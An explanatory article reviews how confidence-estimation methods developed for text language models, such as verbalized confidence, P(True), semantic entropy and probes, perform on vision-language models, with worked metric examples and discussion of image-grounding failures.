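# Do confidence methods developed for language models work on vision-language models?

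## What is a confidence estimate, and how is it judged?

A confidence estimate is a score for how likely a particular answer is to be correct. Researchers have devised many ways to compute such scores for large language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A vision-language model is a language model that also receives an image and answers in words. Researchers developed most of the scoring methods before these models existed or separately from them. Whether the methods still work on vision-language models depends on how the models are built and on what "work" means.

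### How a vision-language model answers

Most current vision-language models have three parts, which *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making them cheaper to run, sets out. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of numerical vectors, roughly one per patch of the picture. A small network called the projector maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, and the results are the visual tokens. The language model then receives a single sequence, usually the visual tokens first and the question after them, and writes its answer one token at a time. With V for the visual tokens and X for the text of the question, the probability of an answer of L tokens is

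$$p(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid V, X) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, X, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Without V, this is the formula for an ordinary language model. A vision-language model therefore still has next-token probabilities and internal activations, and it can still give several sampled answers to one question. Nearly every confidence method from the text literature uses one or more of these.

The language part of a vision-language model has usually been trained beforehand as a separate model. The developers of LLaVA, an open model family used in many of the experiments, started from a finished language model, Vicuna. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two training stages that followed. The first stage trained only the projector and kept the encoder and the language model fixed. The second trained the projector and the language model together on instructions about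 images. The language model inside LLaVA therefore differs slightly from the original Vicuna, which complicates every comparison between the two.

The usual test for these models is visual question answering, where each item has an image, a question about it in plain language, and a reference answer. *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding* (2025) gives typical items from VQAv2, a standard dataset, such as "What does the sign say?" ("No cursing"), "What color is the engine?" ("Red"), and "Are most of the people wearing hats?" ("No"). Other datasets use medical scans, financial charts or college exam questions with figures, and the expected answer may be a single letter or several sentences.

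A model will usually answer any of these fluently, even when it is wrong, and the wording gives the user little warning. A confidence score is meant to supply that warning. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* that a system that can identify doubtful answers can abstain, hand the question to a person, run a check or call a stronger model. If the picture is a medical scan or the view from a car, a wrong answer that sounds certain may be worse than no answer.

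### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence score has two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers scored 80% are correct. Discrimination means that correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones, whatever the absolute values.

Measuring either one requires grading every answer as correct or incorrect, and recent work usually uses another language model to do this. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini as the grader for VLCB, its benchmark of confidence estimators on five vision-language models and seven datasets. One author regraded a sample without seeing GPT-5-mini's grades and agreed with it on 342 of 348 answers. All six disagreements were on the datasets where correct and incorrect answers are hardest to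 tell apart.

Let there be n answers, with s<sub>i</sub> the score of answer i, between 0 and 1, and o<sub>i</sub> equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins B<sub>1</sub>, …, B<sub>M</sub> by score, commonly ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean score:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

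The Brier score is the mean squared distance between score and outcome. It responds to calibration and to discrimination together, and lower is better, as with ECE:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - o_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half:

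$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it. Some papers score uncertainty instead of confidence and treat wrong answers as the thing to detect. This gives the same AUROC because it reverses both the order of the scores and the labels.

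Coverage at a fixed risk is closest to what an operator cares about. The system answers only when the score reaches a threshold τ. Coverage is the share of questions it then answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\mathrm{Cov}@r = \max_{\tau}\ \mathrm{Cov}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Risk}(\tau) \le r$$

Seifi and colleagues set r at 20% and calculate the maximum possible coverage. If the model's accuracy is a, a perfect ranking achieves a coverage of a/(1 − r), because the system gives all its correct answers and then adds wrong ones until its error rate reaches r. At 62% accuracy, the maximum is 0.78. Coverage therefore depends heavily on the model's accuracy, and on an easy dataset it no longer separates the estimators. On ScienceQA, where their twelve models average 84.9% accuracy, almost every kind of estimator reached a coverage between 0.90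 and 0.95.

### Ten answers, scored three ways

Suppose a model answers ten questions. An estimator scores five of the answers 0.9 and the other five 0.6, and three in each group are correct. The first group has a gap of 0.3 between score and accuracy, the second has none, and each holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. The squared errors add up to 2.85, so their mean, the Brier score, is 0.285. AUROC compares each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher score in 6 of the 24 pairs, the lower score in 6 and the same score in 12. A tie counts as half, so AUROC is 0.5.

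An ECE of 0.15 is modest for this field, but a high confidence score in this example gives no information about which answers to trust. Two other ways of scoring the same ten answers show how much the measures can differ.

| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9, five at 0.6, three correct in each | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All ten at 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0 |
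| Six correct at 0.99, four wrong at 0.95 | 0.374 | 0.361 | 1 | 0.6 |

The constant score in the second row is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among answers. The estimator in the third row is very overconfident but ranks answers perfectly, so a threshold between 0.95 and 0.99 would reject every wrong answer. (Its coverage is 0.6 rather than the theoretical 0.75 because the four wrong answers share one score, so any threshold accepts all of them or none.) The constant is better even on the Brier score. However, a correction fitted on held-out answers can fix the third estimator's overconfidence, while no correction can make a constant score rank answers.

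In practice, a constant score can do about as well on ECE as a real confidence method. Seifi and colleagues fitted a correction that mapped each method's raw scores to error probabilities. Afterwards, every method had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.13, and so did a constant prediction of the error rate. The methods still had different Brier scores, which ranked them in much the same order as AUROC.

AUROC can also mislead when it is calculated over pooled datasets of unequal difficulty, as in the main VLCB results. DeepSeek-VL2, one of the five models, answers 84% of the questions correctly on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, and 11% on the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, a college-level exam set. The counts that Khanmohammadi and colleagues publish for this model imply that an estimator giving each answer only the average accuracy of its dataset would have a pooled AUROC of about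 0.75 and an ECE of zero, even though it cannot rank answers within any one dataset. They also report results for each dataset, which are a safer guide to whether a method can rank answers to similar questions.

### Four meanings of "transfer"

The claim that a confidence method transfers from text to images can mean four different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

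The least demanding standard is that the method can be run at all. This can be tested by applying the published procedure to a vision-language model and seeing what has to change. Often little does, but SAPLMA, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, needs a different input. The original version reads the activation at the end of a standalone statement, such as a sentence naming a capital city. A typical answer about an image, such as "red", is neither true nor false without the question and the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore used the activation after the image, question and answer, so their result applies to an adapted SAPLMA.

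The method may also beat chance, meaning that its AUROC is above 0.5, preferably within a single dataset and with an error margin. The result can depend heavily on the setup, as it does for P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" or "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Its AUROC averaged 0.56 over the five models in VLCB and 0.71 over the twelve that Seifi and colleagues tested, with different prompts and questions. These results don't settle whether P(True) works on images.

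A method can also beat chance on image questions but rank lower against other methods than it did on text. Testing this requires ranking the same methods on both text and image questions, under the same protocol. Comparing one paper's text results with another's image results is a poor substitute, because the competing methods, the models and the kinds of answer will also differ.

Finally, some parts of a confidence method are fitted to data, such as the weights of a trained classifier or the threshold below which a system declines to answer. To test whether these parts transfer, one fits them on one source, freezes them and applies them to another. VLCB does this across image datasets. It trains estimators on 20,000 questions from GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, then tests them on held-out GQA questions and six datasets not used in training. All of these estimators are trained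 on the vision-language model's own activations on image questions, so the benchmark does not test whether weights learned on text would transfer to a vision-language model.

A confidence method can rank answers well and still misclassify many of them at a fixed threshold. Seifi and colleagues chose one threshold for each model and method, using a small mixed sample of all their benchmarks, and applied it to every benchmark. On ScienceQA, P(True) ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.77, but the fixed threshold correctly sorted only 64.3% of them into trustworthy and doubtful. Labelling every answer trustworthy would have been right 84.9% of the time.

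### Why a poor result needs a text-only control

If a confidence method does well on text but badly on a vision-language model, the image is only one of at least three possible causes. Training on images also changed the model's language part, and the questions differ in difficulty and in the length of the answers they require.

Answer length alone can change how the methods rank. Seifi and colleagues ran the benchmark MM-Vet twice with the same images and questions, asking first for short final answers and then for detailed ones. With detailed answers, the AUROC of a method based on the spread of next-token probabilities fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while that of P(True) rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Someone who compares long answers to text questions with one-word answers to image questions could mistake the effect of length for an effect of vision.

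A proper control uses the same estimator for three measurements: the original language model on a text question, the vision-language model on the same text question, and the vision-language model on the same question presented as an image. The difference between the first two is the effect of the training, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the input's form.

Studies disagree on whether vision-language training worsens calibration. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and its parent language model, Vicuna, identical multiple-choice questions with no image. LLaVA had an ECE of 0.42 and Vicuna 0.20, and LLaVA's accuracy was 14 points lower. Chen and colleagues had earlier compared the same pair on a sample of MMLU, a broad text-only exam that was also part of the later test. They found an ECE of 0.224 for LLaVA and 0.213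 for Vicuna, with LLaVA slightly more accurate. Across their three other pairs, calibration worsened once and improved twice. The two studies used different samples of questions and perhaps different prompts, and either could explain the disagreement. If the larger gap is real, a vision-language model can be badly calibrated even when it is given no image.

The second comparison requires changing the form of the content while keeping the content the same, which is hard. A caption loses some of a photograph's detail. When Kim and colleagues replaced photographs with captions, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 88% to 72% and its ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.25. ECE was only 0.15 with images generated from the captions, so lost detail probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though an image generator can also add plausible details that the caption left out.

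*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a better matched comparison. It used IsoBench, which presents the same problem as a picture or as text, for example a function as a graph or as a formula, and asked each model to state its confidence in words. GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 0.431 and 0.200. OpenAI's o3 had a lower ECE with images (0.037) than with text (0.081). Most of the models did worse with images, but the text versions were also easier to solve, at least in mathematics, and a model whose stated confidence stays high while its accuracy drops will have a larger ECE for that reason alone. These figures also don't show whether the models gave their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones.

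The closest match between text and image inputs comes from printing a text passage as an image. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) did this and first checked that the model could read the images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B transcribed them almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 for overlap with the original text. Models still used the printed passages differently from the same words supplied as text. Because misreading is very unlikely, a change in a confidence score under this setup would be hard to attribute to anything except the form of the input, although images of text are very different from photographs of real scenes.

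Few studies of confidence include such a control. Seifi and colleagues compare more models than VLCB does, but they leave the matched test against text-only models to future work.

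## Which confidence methods were established on text, and how do they work?

Confidence methods for language models differ mainly in the source of the score, which can be the model's stated confidence, the probabilities of its next tokens, the spread of several sampled answers, or its internal activations. The source also determines who can use the method. Anyone who can chat with a model can ask how sure it is, but reading its activations requires access to its weights.

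| Method | What the score is | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | A number or phrase that the model writes with its answer | Text output | Almost none |
| Self-Probing | A number that the model writes in a separate chat | Text output | One more reply |
| P(True) | The probability of "true" when the model is asked about its answer | Token probabilities | One more pass |
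| Token entropy, sequence likelihood | A summary of the next-token probabilities | Token probabilities | None, if stored while answering |
| Semantic entropy, kernel language entropy | The spread of meanings among sampled answers | Text output | Usually five to ten more answers, plus a model that compares them |
| P(IK), SAPLMA, InternalInspector | The output of a trained classifier | Weights, and graded answers for training | At most one more pass |

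The text experiments described here mostly used models released between 2020 and 2023, such as GPT-3, OPT, Llama 2 and GPT-4, which their developers have since replaced. Researchers adopted each method because of its scores in these experiments, but those scores are a poor guide to how well it would work on a current model.

### Verbalized confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this as an alternative to using the model's token probabilities. Developers train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. This training tends to concentrate probability on the preferred answer, and it generally made Llama-2-70B's token probabilities less well calibrated. Some companies also kept their models' token probabilities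 private.

Tian and colleagues tried several ways of prompting for confidence on five chat models and three sets of factual questions. They asked for an answer and a probability together, for the probability in a second turn, or for several guesses with a probability for each. They also let the models choose a phrase such as "likely", which the researchers converted to a number using a survey of 123 people. The baseline was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one.

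On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, this baseline had an ECE of 0.256 for ChatGPT. Asking for one answer and its probability reduced it only to 0.234, but asking for four guesses reduced it to 0.065. For GPT-4, four guesses reduced ECE from 0.219 to 0.056. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research, in which people became less overconfident after considering alternatives.

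The ranking of answers improved much less. The study measured ranking by the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, not AUROC. On SciQ, ChatGPT's score rose only from 0.752 to 0.763. For Claude 1, every verbalized method ranked answers worse than the baseline on all three datasets.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found similar weaknesses across five models and eight datasets, mostly of reasoning problems. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 had an average AUROC of 0.63, and the other four models had between 0.51 and 0.56. In one test, GPT-4 reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 93.6% of them and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but a constant score cannot identify the wrong answers.

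Xiong and colleagues also tested Self-Probing, in which they gave the model the question and proposed answer in a fresh chat and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They reasoned that people often spot errors more easily in someone else's work than in their own. Of the prompting strategies, Self-Probing gave the most consistent improvement on GPT-4, while asking for several guesses worked best on GPT-3.5.

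All these prompts work only if a higher stated number means the model is more likely to be right. Xiong and colleagues suspect that models partly imitate how people express confidence. Adding an image could further weaken the link between stated confidence and accuracy, because wording learned from text may not reflect how much of the image the vision encoder captured.

### P(True)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so they used that format to have a model evaluate its own answers. The model first samples an answer. A new prompt then shows the question with the proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The confidence score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to (A). Because this score is a token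 probability, it can take any value between 0 and 1 and doesn't bunch at round numbers as written percentages do.

The researchers tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, school mathematics and programming. Answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. This difference was bigger for larger models.

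These results depended on the prompt. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Including twenty examples in the prompt helped, mainly with calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped on short-answer tasks, though less on long solutions and programs. This version takes more compute because the model has to generate the extra samples.

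Tian and colleagues had less success with P(True), which they estimated for ChatGPT by repeated sampling. On SciQ, it ranked answers less well than agreement among samples did, scoring 0.677 against 0.752 on their accuracy-coverage measure. Results for P(True) were therefore already mixed on text before the two image benchmarks produced conflicting results.

P(True) depends on answers being easier to check than to produce. Kadavath and colleagues found that, even on text, models had more trouble judging their own samples than judging options written by people. When a model checks an answer about an image, it normally uses the same visual tokens it used to produce the answer. If the encoder lost a small object, checking gives the model no more information about it.

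### Token entropy and sequence likelihood

At each step a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary W. Token entropy measures how widely that probability is spread. With x for everything in the prompt, the entropy at step j of the answer is

$$H_j = -\sum_{w \in W} p(w \mid x, y_{<j}) \log p(w \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The likelihood of an answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Entropy also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over other tokens, so it can change while the likelihood stays the same. Suppose a model answers "red" with probability 0.6. The entropy is 0.67 if the remaining 0.4 is all on "orange", and 1.23 if it is split evenly among four other colours.

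Each token in an answer has its own entropy, and Seifi and colleagues summarise these by the mean or the maximum. The maximum can pick out a single doubtful word in an otherwise predictable sentence. Likelihood falls as an answer gets longer, because each token multiplies it by a number below 1, so long answers look doubtful even when they are right. Dividing the logarithm of the likelihood by the number of tokens removes this effect. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this correction assumes longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones. They found that the correction mattered a great deal on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and not at all on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are a word or a short phrase.

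On text, these scores did somewhat better than stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues reported an overall AUROC on GPT-3 of 0.605 for these scores and 0.522 for stated confidence. They also tried using only the probability of the tokens that carry the result, such as "35" at the end of a worked solution. This was among the better variants, but most AUROC values were still between 0.5 and 0.6.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their base models had well-calibrated probabilities on lettered multiple-choice questions, while versions trained on human feedback were badly overconfident. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely corrected the overconfidence on three evaluations of this kind.

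Token probabilities measure a model's uncertainty about the next token, which only sometimes reflects uncertainty about the facts. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the last. Images create another way for a likely word to be wrong. When asked the color of a green banana in a picture, a model may give "yellow" a very high probability from the language prior alone.

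### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

One can also estimate confidence without the probabilities, by asking the model the same question several times and counting how many sampled answers agree with the original. Xiong and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 with five samples. On GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, the AUROC was 0.927, against 0.548 for stated confidence. The average over five datasets was 0.730, against 0.564. The method suits mathematics because it is easy to tell when two numerical answers are the same.

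Free text is harder to compare. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so counting strings exaggerates the disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues devised semantic entropy to remove this effect, in three steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A smaller model, trained to recognise whether one text follows from another, compares them in pairs, and two answers belong together if each follows from the other. The question accompanies each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a statement.
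3. Estimate the probability q<sub>k</sub> of each group and compute the entropy over all the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

A group's probability can be estimated from the likelihoods of its answers. When those likelihoods are unavailable, the group's share of the samples can serve as the estimate, so the method also works on models that return only text.

Suppose that six of ten answers have one meaning, three have another and one has a third. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats,

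$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Entropy is 0 when all ten answers are identical and about 2.30 when all ten have different meanings. If the six agreeing answers had come in two wordings, three of each, entropy computed over the exact strings would have been 1.31. Grouping answers by meaning removes the part of the spread that comes only from wording.

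Implementations differ in the last step. Kuhn and colleagues' own estimator averages the negative logarithms of the group probabilities, weighting each group equally. For the three shares above, it gives 1.34 instead of 0.90, so a threshold chosen for one version would be wrong for the other.

The main experiment used OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, with ten sampled answers per question and about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia from memory, and 0.77 on CoQA, where it answers from a passage. It outperformed entropy without grouping and did far better than P(True). On TriviaQA, the samples had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

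The researchers graded answers crudely, counting an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference passed a fairly low threshold. They got similar results with other criteria. A sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best, since lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones produced too many poor answers.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) limits its claim to confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. This limit is important because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of 0. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises the results as consistently better than those of token-level scores, on open-domain questions and on long answers.

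Grouping also forces a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same. "A brown dog" implies "a dog", but the reverse doesn't hold, so semantic entropy treats them as being as different as "a dog" and "a car". *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) replaces the groups with a matrix K, called a semantic kernel, that records how similar each pair of answers is. In the version that Seifi and colleagues use, the similarity depends on whether entailment holds in both directions, one or neither. The score is the von Neumann entropy of the matrix, which is the ordinary entropy of its eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub> once these sum to 1:

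$$\mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

Suppose there are only two answers, with similarity s on a scale from 0 to 1. The eigenvalues are then (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 for unrelated answers, 0.56 for a similarity of one half, and 0 for identical answers. If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the result is the same as semantic entropy. In the example with ten answers, those similarities would give nonzero eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score would again be 0.90.

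Both scores take a lot of compute, mostly to generate the samples, since the comparison model is small and adds little. Seifi and colleagues put the total at eleven times the compute of a single answer with ten samples, and six times with five.

The method depends on doubt showing up as varied samples, and an image could break that assumption. All ten samples normally start from the same visual tokens. If the encoder has turned a 3 on a gauge into something that looks like an 8, the model may answer "8" ten times, and the entropy will be 0. Short answers also leave little spread to measure. On multiple-choice image questions, Seifi and colleagues found an average of only 1.4 to 2.3 distinct meanings per ten samples.

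### Probes

A probe is a classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Unlike the other methods, it needs training data, namely a large set of questions with the model's answers graded as right or wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues built an early version called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It scores the question before the model answers. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers. A question with 20 correct answers entered the training set 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They added a small output layer and trained the whole model, including that layer, to predict the label from the question's last token. In VLCB, Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a lighter version that leaves the vision-language model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its activations.

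The original 52-billion-parameter P(IK) model, trained only on TriviaQA, had an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions. Its results on other tasks varied widely:

| Test task | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
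| GSM8K (not used in training) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The probe generalized to new tasks to some degree, but it was often poorly calibrated on them. On LAMBADA, the version trained on trivia gave low scores to almost every item. A version with broader training did better, even on GSM8K, which was in neither version's training data.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflects a particular model's ability to answer a question or just the question's difficulty. They examined the questions that only one of two 12-billion-parameter models, trained on different data, answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other got right. The difference is in the expected direction but small, so much of the score probably reflects general difficulty.

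That could be a serious weakness with images, because the same question, "How many people are there?", is easy for a portrait and hard for a crowded stadium. But P(IK) did respond to other material in the prompt. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added an encyclopedia article containing the answer. Visual tokens are also part of the prompt, so a probe could in principle respond to them too.

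SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reads the activations after the statement or answer is complete, so its score can reflect what the model wrote, unlike that of P(IK). Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) note in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* that SAPLMA's success depends on which layer it reads, and they tested three variants that use different layers. InternalInspector (Beigi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this choice by using every layer. A trained encoder condenses the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, along with the running state passed between layers, into one score.

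All three probes rely on correct answers having similar activations in training and in use. In the VLCB paper, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) argue that images break this assumption because an ordinary probe is trained on one set of activations per question, with no example of the same question without its image. The probe may therefore give the same score to an answer based on the image and to a lucky guess from the language prior. This is plausible, but a probe won't necessarily fail, since activations that depend on the image may still differ from those behind a guess in ways that ordinary training can pick up.

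### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods test how stable an answer is when the input or an internal activation changes. Prompt ensembles, for example, reword the prompt, while CCPS (Khanmohammadi et al., 2025) shifts an internal activation. These methods assume that a correct answer withstands such changes better than a wrong one. That assumption could fail with images, because a model that misreads an image the same way every time, or ignores it, may give a stable wrong answer.

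## What changes when the model is also given an image?

A vision-language model receives the image and the question as one sequence, but this design doesn't force its answer to depend on the image. Even when it does, the model may misread the image and still be nearly certain. Either problem can break the link between confidence and correctness that the text methods rely on. A more practical difficulty is that some answers mean nothing without the image.

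### Answers from the language prior

Khanmohammadi and colleagues call an answer visually ungrounded when the model produces it from the language prior without using the image. Such an answer can still be correct. A model that calls every banana yellow will be right about most pictures of bananas, so its high confidence will look justified.

In the extreme case the image has no influence at all, so that

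$$p(y \mid V, X) = p(y \mid X)$$

Any score calculated from these probabilities then depends only on the question. Every picture paired with the same question gets the same answer and the same score, so the score can't separate the pictures where the answer is right from those where it is wrong.

A benchmark may not reveal that a model's confidence ignores the image. Suppose it contains two questions, each asked about 100 pictures. A model that never uses the image gives the same answer to the first question every time, with a confidence of 0.9, and the same answer to the second, with a confidence of 0.3. If those answers are right for 90 and 30 of the pictures respectively, ECE is 0 and AUROC is 0.81. Both figures are good, even though the confidence scores can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Reporting each dataset separately doesn't help if both questions belong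 to the same dataset.

It is harder to establish how closely real models resemble this extreme case. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite evidence about attention and about blank images.

The attention result comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution*. An attention head is a component that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the calculation, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 of them. The researchers asked this model to describe 1,500 photographs and marked any object it named that was missing from the photograph's labels as a hallucination. They then switched off one component c at a time and measured how much the probability of the m hallucinated words fell:

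$$I_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t \in H}\bigl[P_M(y_t) - P_{M \setminus c}(y_t)\bigr]$$

Here H is the set of positions of the hallucinated words, M is the full model and M∖c is the model without the component. Both probabilities are conditional on the image, the request and the preceding words. Some heads matter for every kind of word, so for each head the researchers calculated the same quantity on words that were not hallucinated and subtracted it.

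The heads with the largest difference, which Yang and colleagues call hallucination heads, gave 4.75 times as much attention to text as to the image. The heads at the other end of the scale divided their attention much more evenly. Much of the bias toward text seems to come from Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA. Yang and colleagues gave Vicuna the same questions and responses, with a placeholder for the image, and compared how the two models' heads distributed attention over the response. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, was 0.84 for the leading hallucination head and 0.63 for the leading head at the other end of the scale. When they repeated LLaVA's training on images, the leading hallucination heads also changed more slowly than the others.

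The ratio of 4.75 describes a small group of heads, chosen for their link to hallucination, in a captioning task. The result depends heavily on which heads are chosen. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026), the measure of imbalance towards text was 5.1 for twenty heads closely linked to hallucination, 2.4 for twenty average heads and 1.5 for twenty heads with little link to it. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) reports that models may neglect the text as well as the image when they hallucinate, so they may not always rely on text.

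Attention also doesn't reliably show what influences an answer. In *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another open model, concentrated their attention on a few visual tokens even when every pixel of the image was identical. In ordinary pictures, setting the visual tokens with the most attention to zero barely changed the model's predictions, while zeroing the remaining tokens often pushed the probabilities of "yes" and "no" close to 50:50. A head that gives most of its attention to text may therefore still pass on essential information from the image. Yang and colleagues have better evidence than the ratio itself, because reducing the attention to text in the hallucination heads reduced hallucination, but increasing the attention to the image had no effect.

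Zeroing most of the visual tokens moved the yes-or-no answers towards 50:50, so the image must have contributed to them. The claim that a model's answers have nearly the same distribution with a real image as with a blank one is therefore too strong as a general statement. Khanmohammadi and colleagues make this claim, citing Woo and colleagues and a study by Fu, Bonnen and others.

In *Hidden in plain sight* (2025), Fu, Bonnen and colleagues tested vision-language models on six tasks that depend on close inspection of a picture, such as finding which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. The models often did no better than chance, and their choices among the lettered options resembled those a model makes when it can't see the picture. Yet the information was available, since probes on the visual representations at every layer were about as accurate as the vision encoder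 on its own. Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret these representations.

*Seeing but Not Believing* reports a similar pattern in several major model families. Early layers mostly attend to text, while deeper layers attend to the relevant part of the image, often even when the answer is wrong. If the evidence reaches the model's activations without affecting its answer, the next-token probabilities may still indicate high confidence, but a probe could in principle detect the mismatch.

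Visual illusions offer a more direct test of whether an answer depends on the picture. A researcher can take a famous illusion, such as two equal lines that appear to differ in length, and edit it so that the well-known answer becomes false. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models gave the same response after such edits. It attributes much of their apparent accuracy on fixed sets of illusions to language priors or memorized templates, though it also lists low image resolution and entangled visual representations as possible causes of failure. Models are unusually likely to have memorized the answers to famous illusions, so the result probably overstates how often they ignore ordinary photographs.

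Together, these studies make it likely that some confident answers depend little on the image, especially when the question has a familiar answer or the visual task is hard. They don't establish how often this happens on a typical benchmark, and they measured attention, hallucination and accuracy rather than confidence scores.

### Misread images and repeated answers

A model can also use the image but misread it the same way every time, an error that semantic entropy doesn't detect. In an example from *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the correct label for a picture is "bag", but the model answers "pouch" in every sample, so semantic entropy is low and the answer looks reliable.

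They suspected that the visual tokens were the cause, because sampled answers vary little when those tokens strongly favor one reading of the image. To test this, they needed to measure how strongly the tokens favor one reading without relying on the answer itself.

They used LogitLens, a technique for reading a model's internal activations as words. A language model normally turns its final activation into a next-token distribution by multiplying it by an output matrix U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Huy and colleagues applied this step to the final-layer activation v<sub>i</sub> of each visual token, where the model doesn't normally produce any words. They then calculated the entropy of each distribution and averaged it over the N visual tokens:

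$$\tilde z_i = \mathrm{softmax}(U v_i), \qquad H_{\mathrm{vis}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(-\sum_{w} \tilde z_i(w)\log \tilde z_i(w)\Bigr)$$

A visual token contributes 0 to this average if all its probability is on "pouch", and 1.10 if its probability is split evenly among "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". Low visual entropy, meaning a low average, counts as a confident reading of the image.

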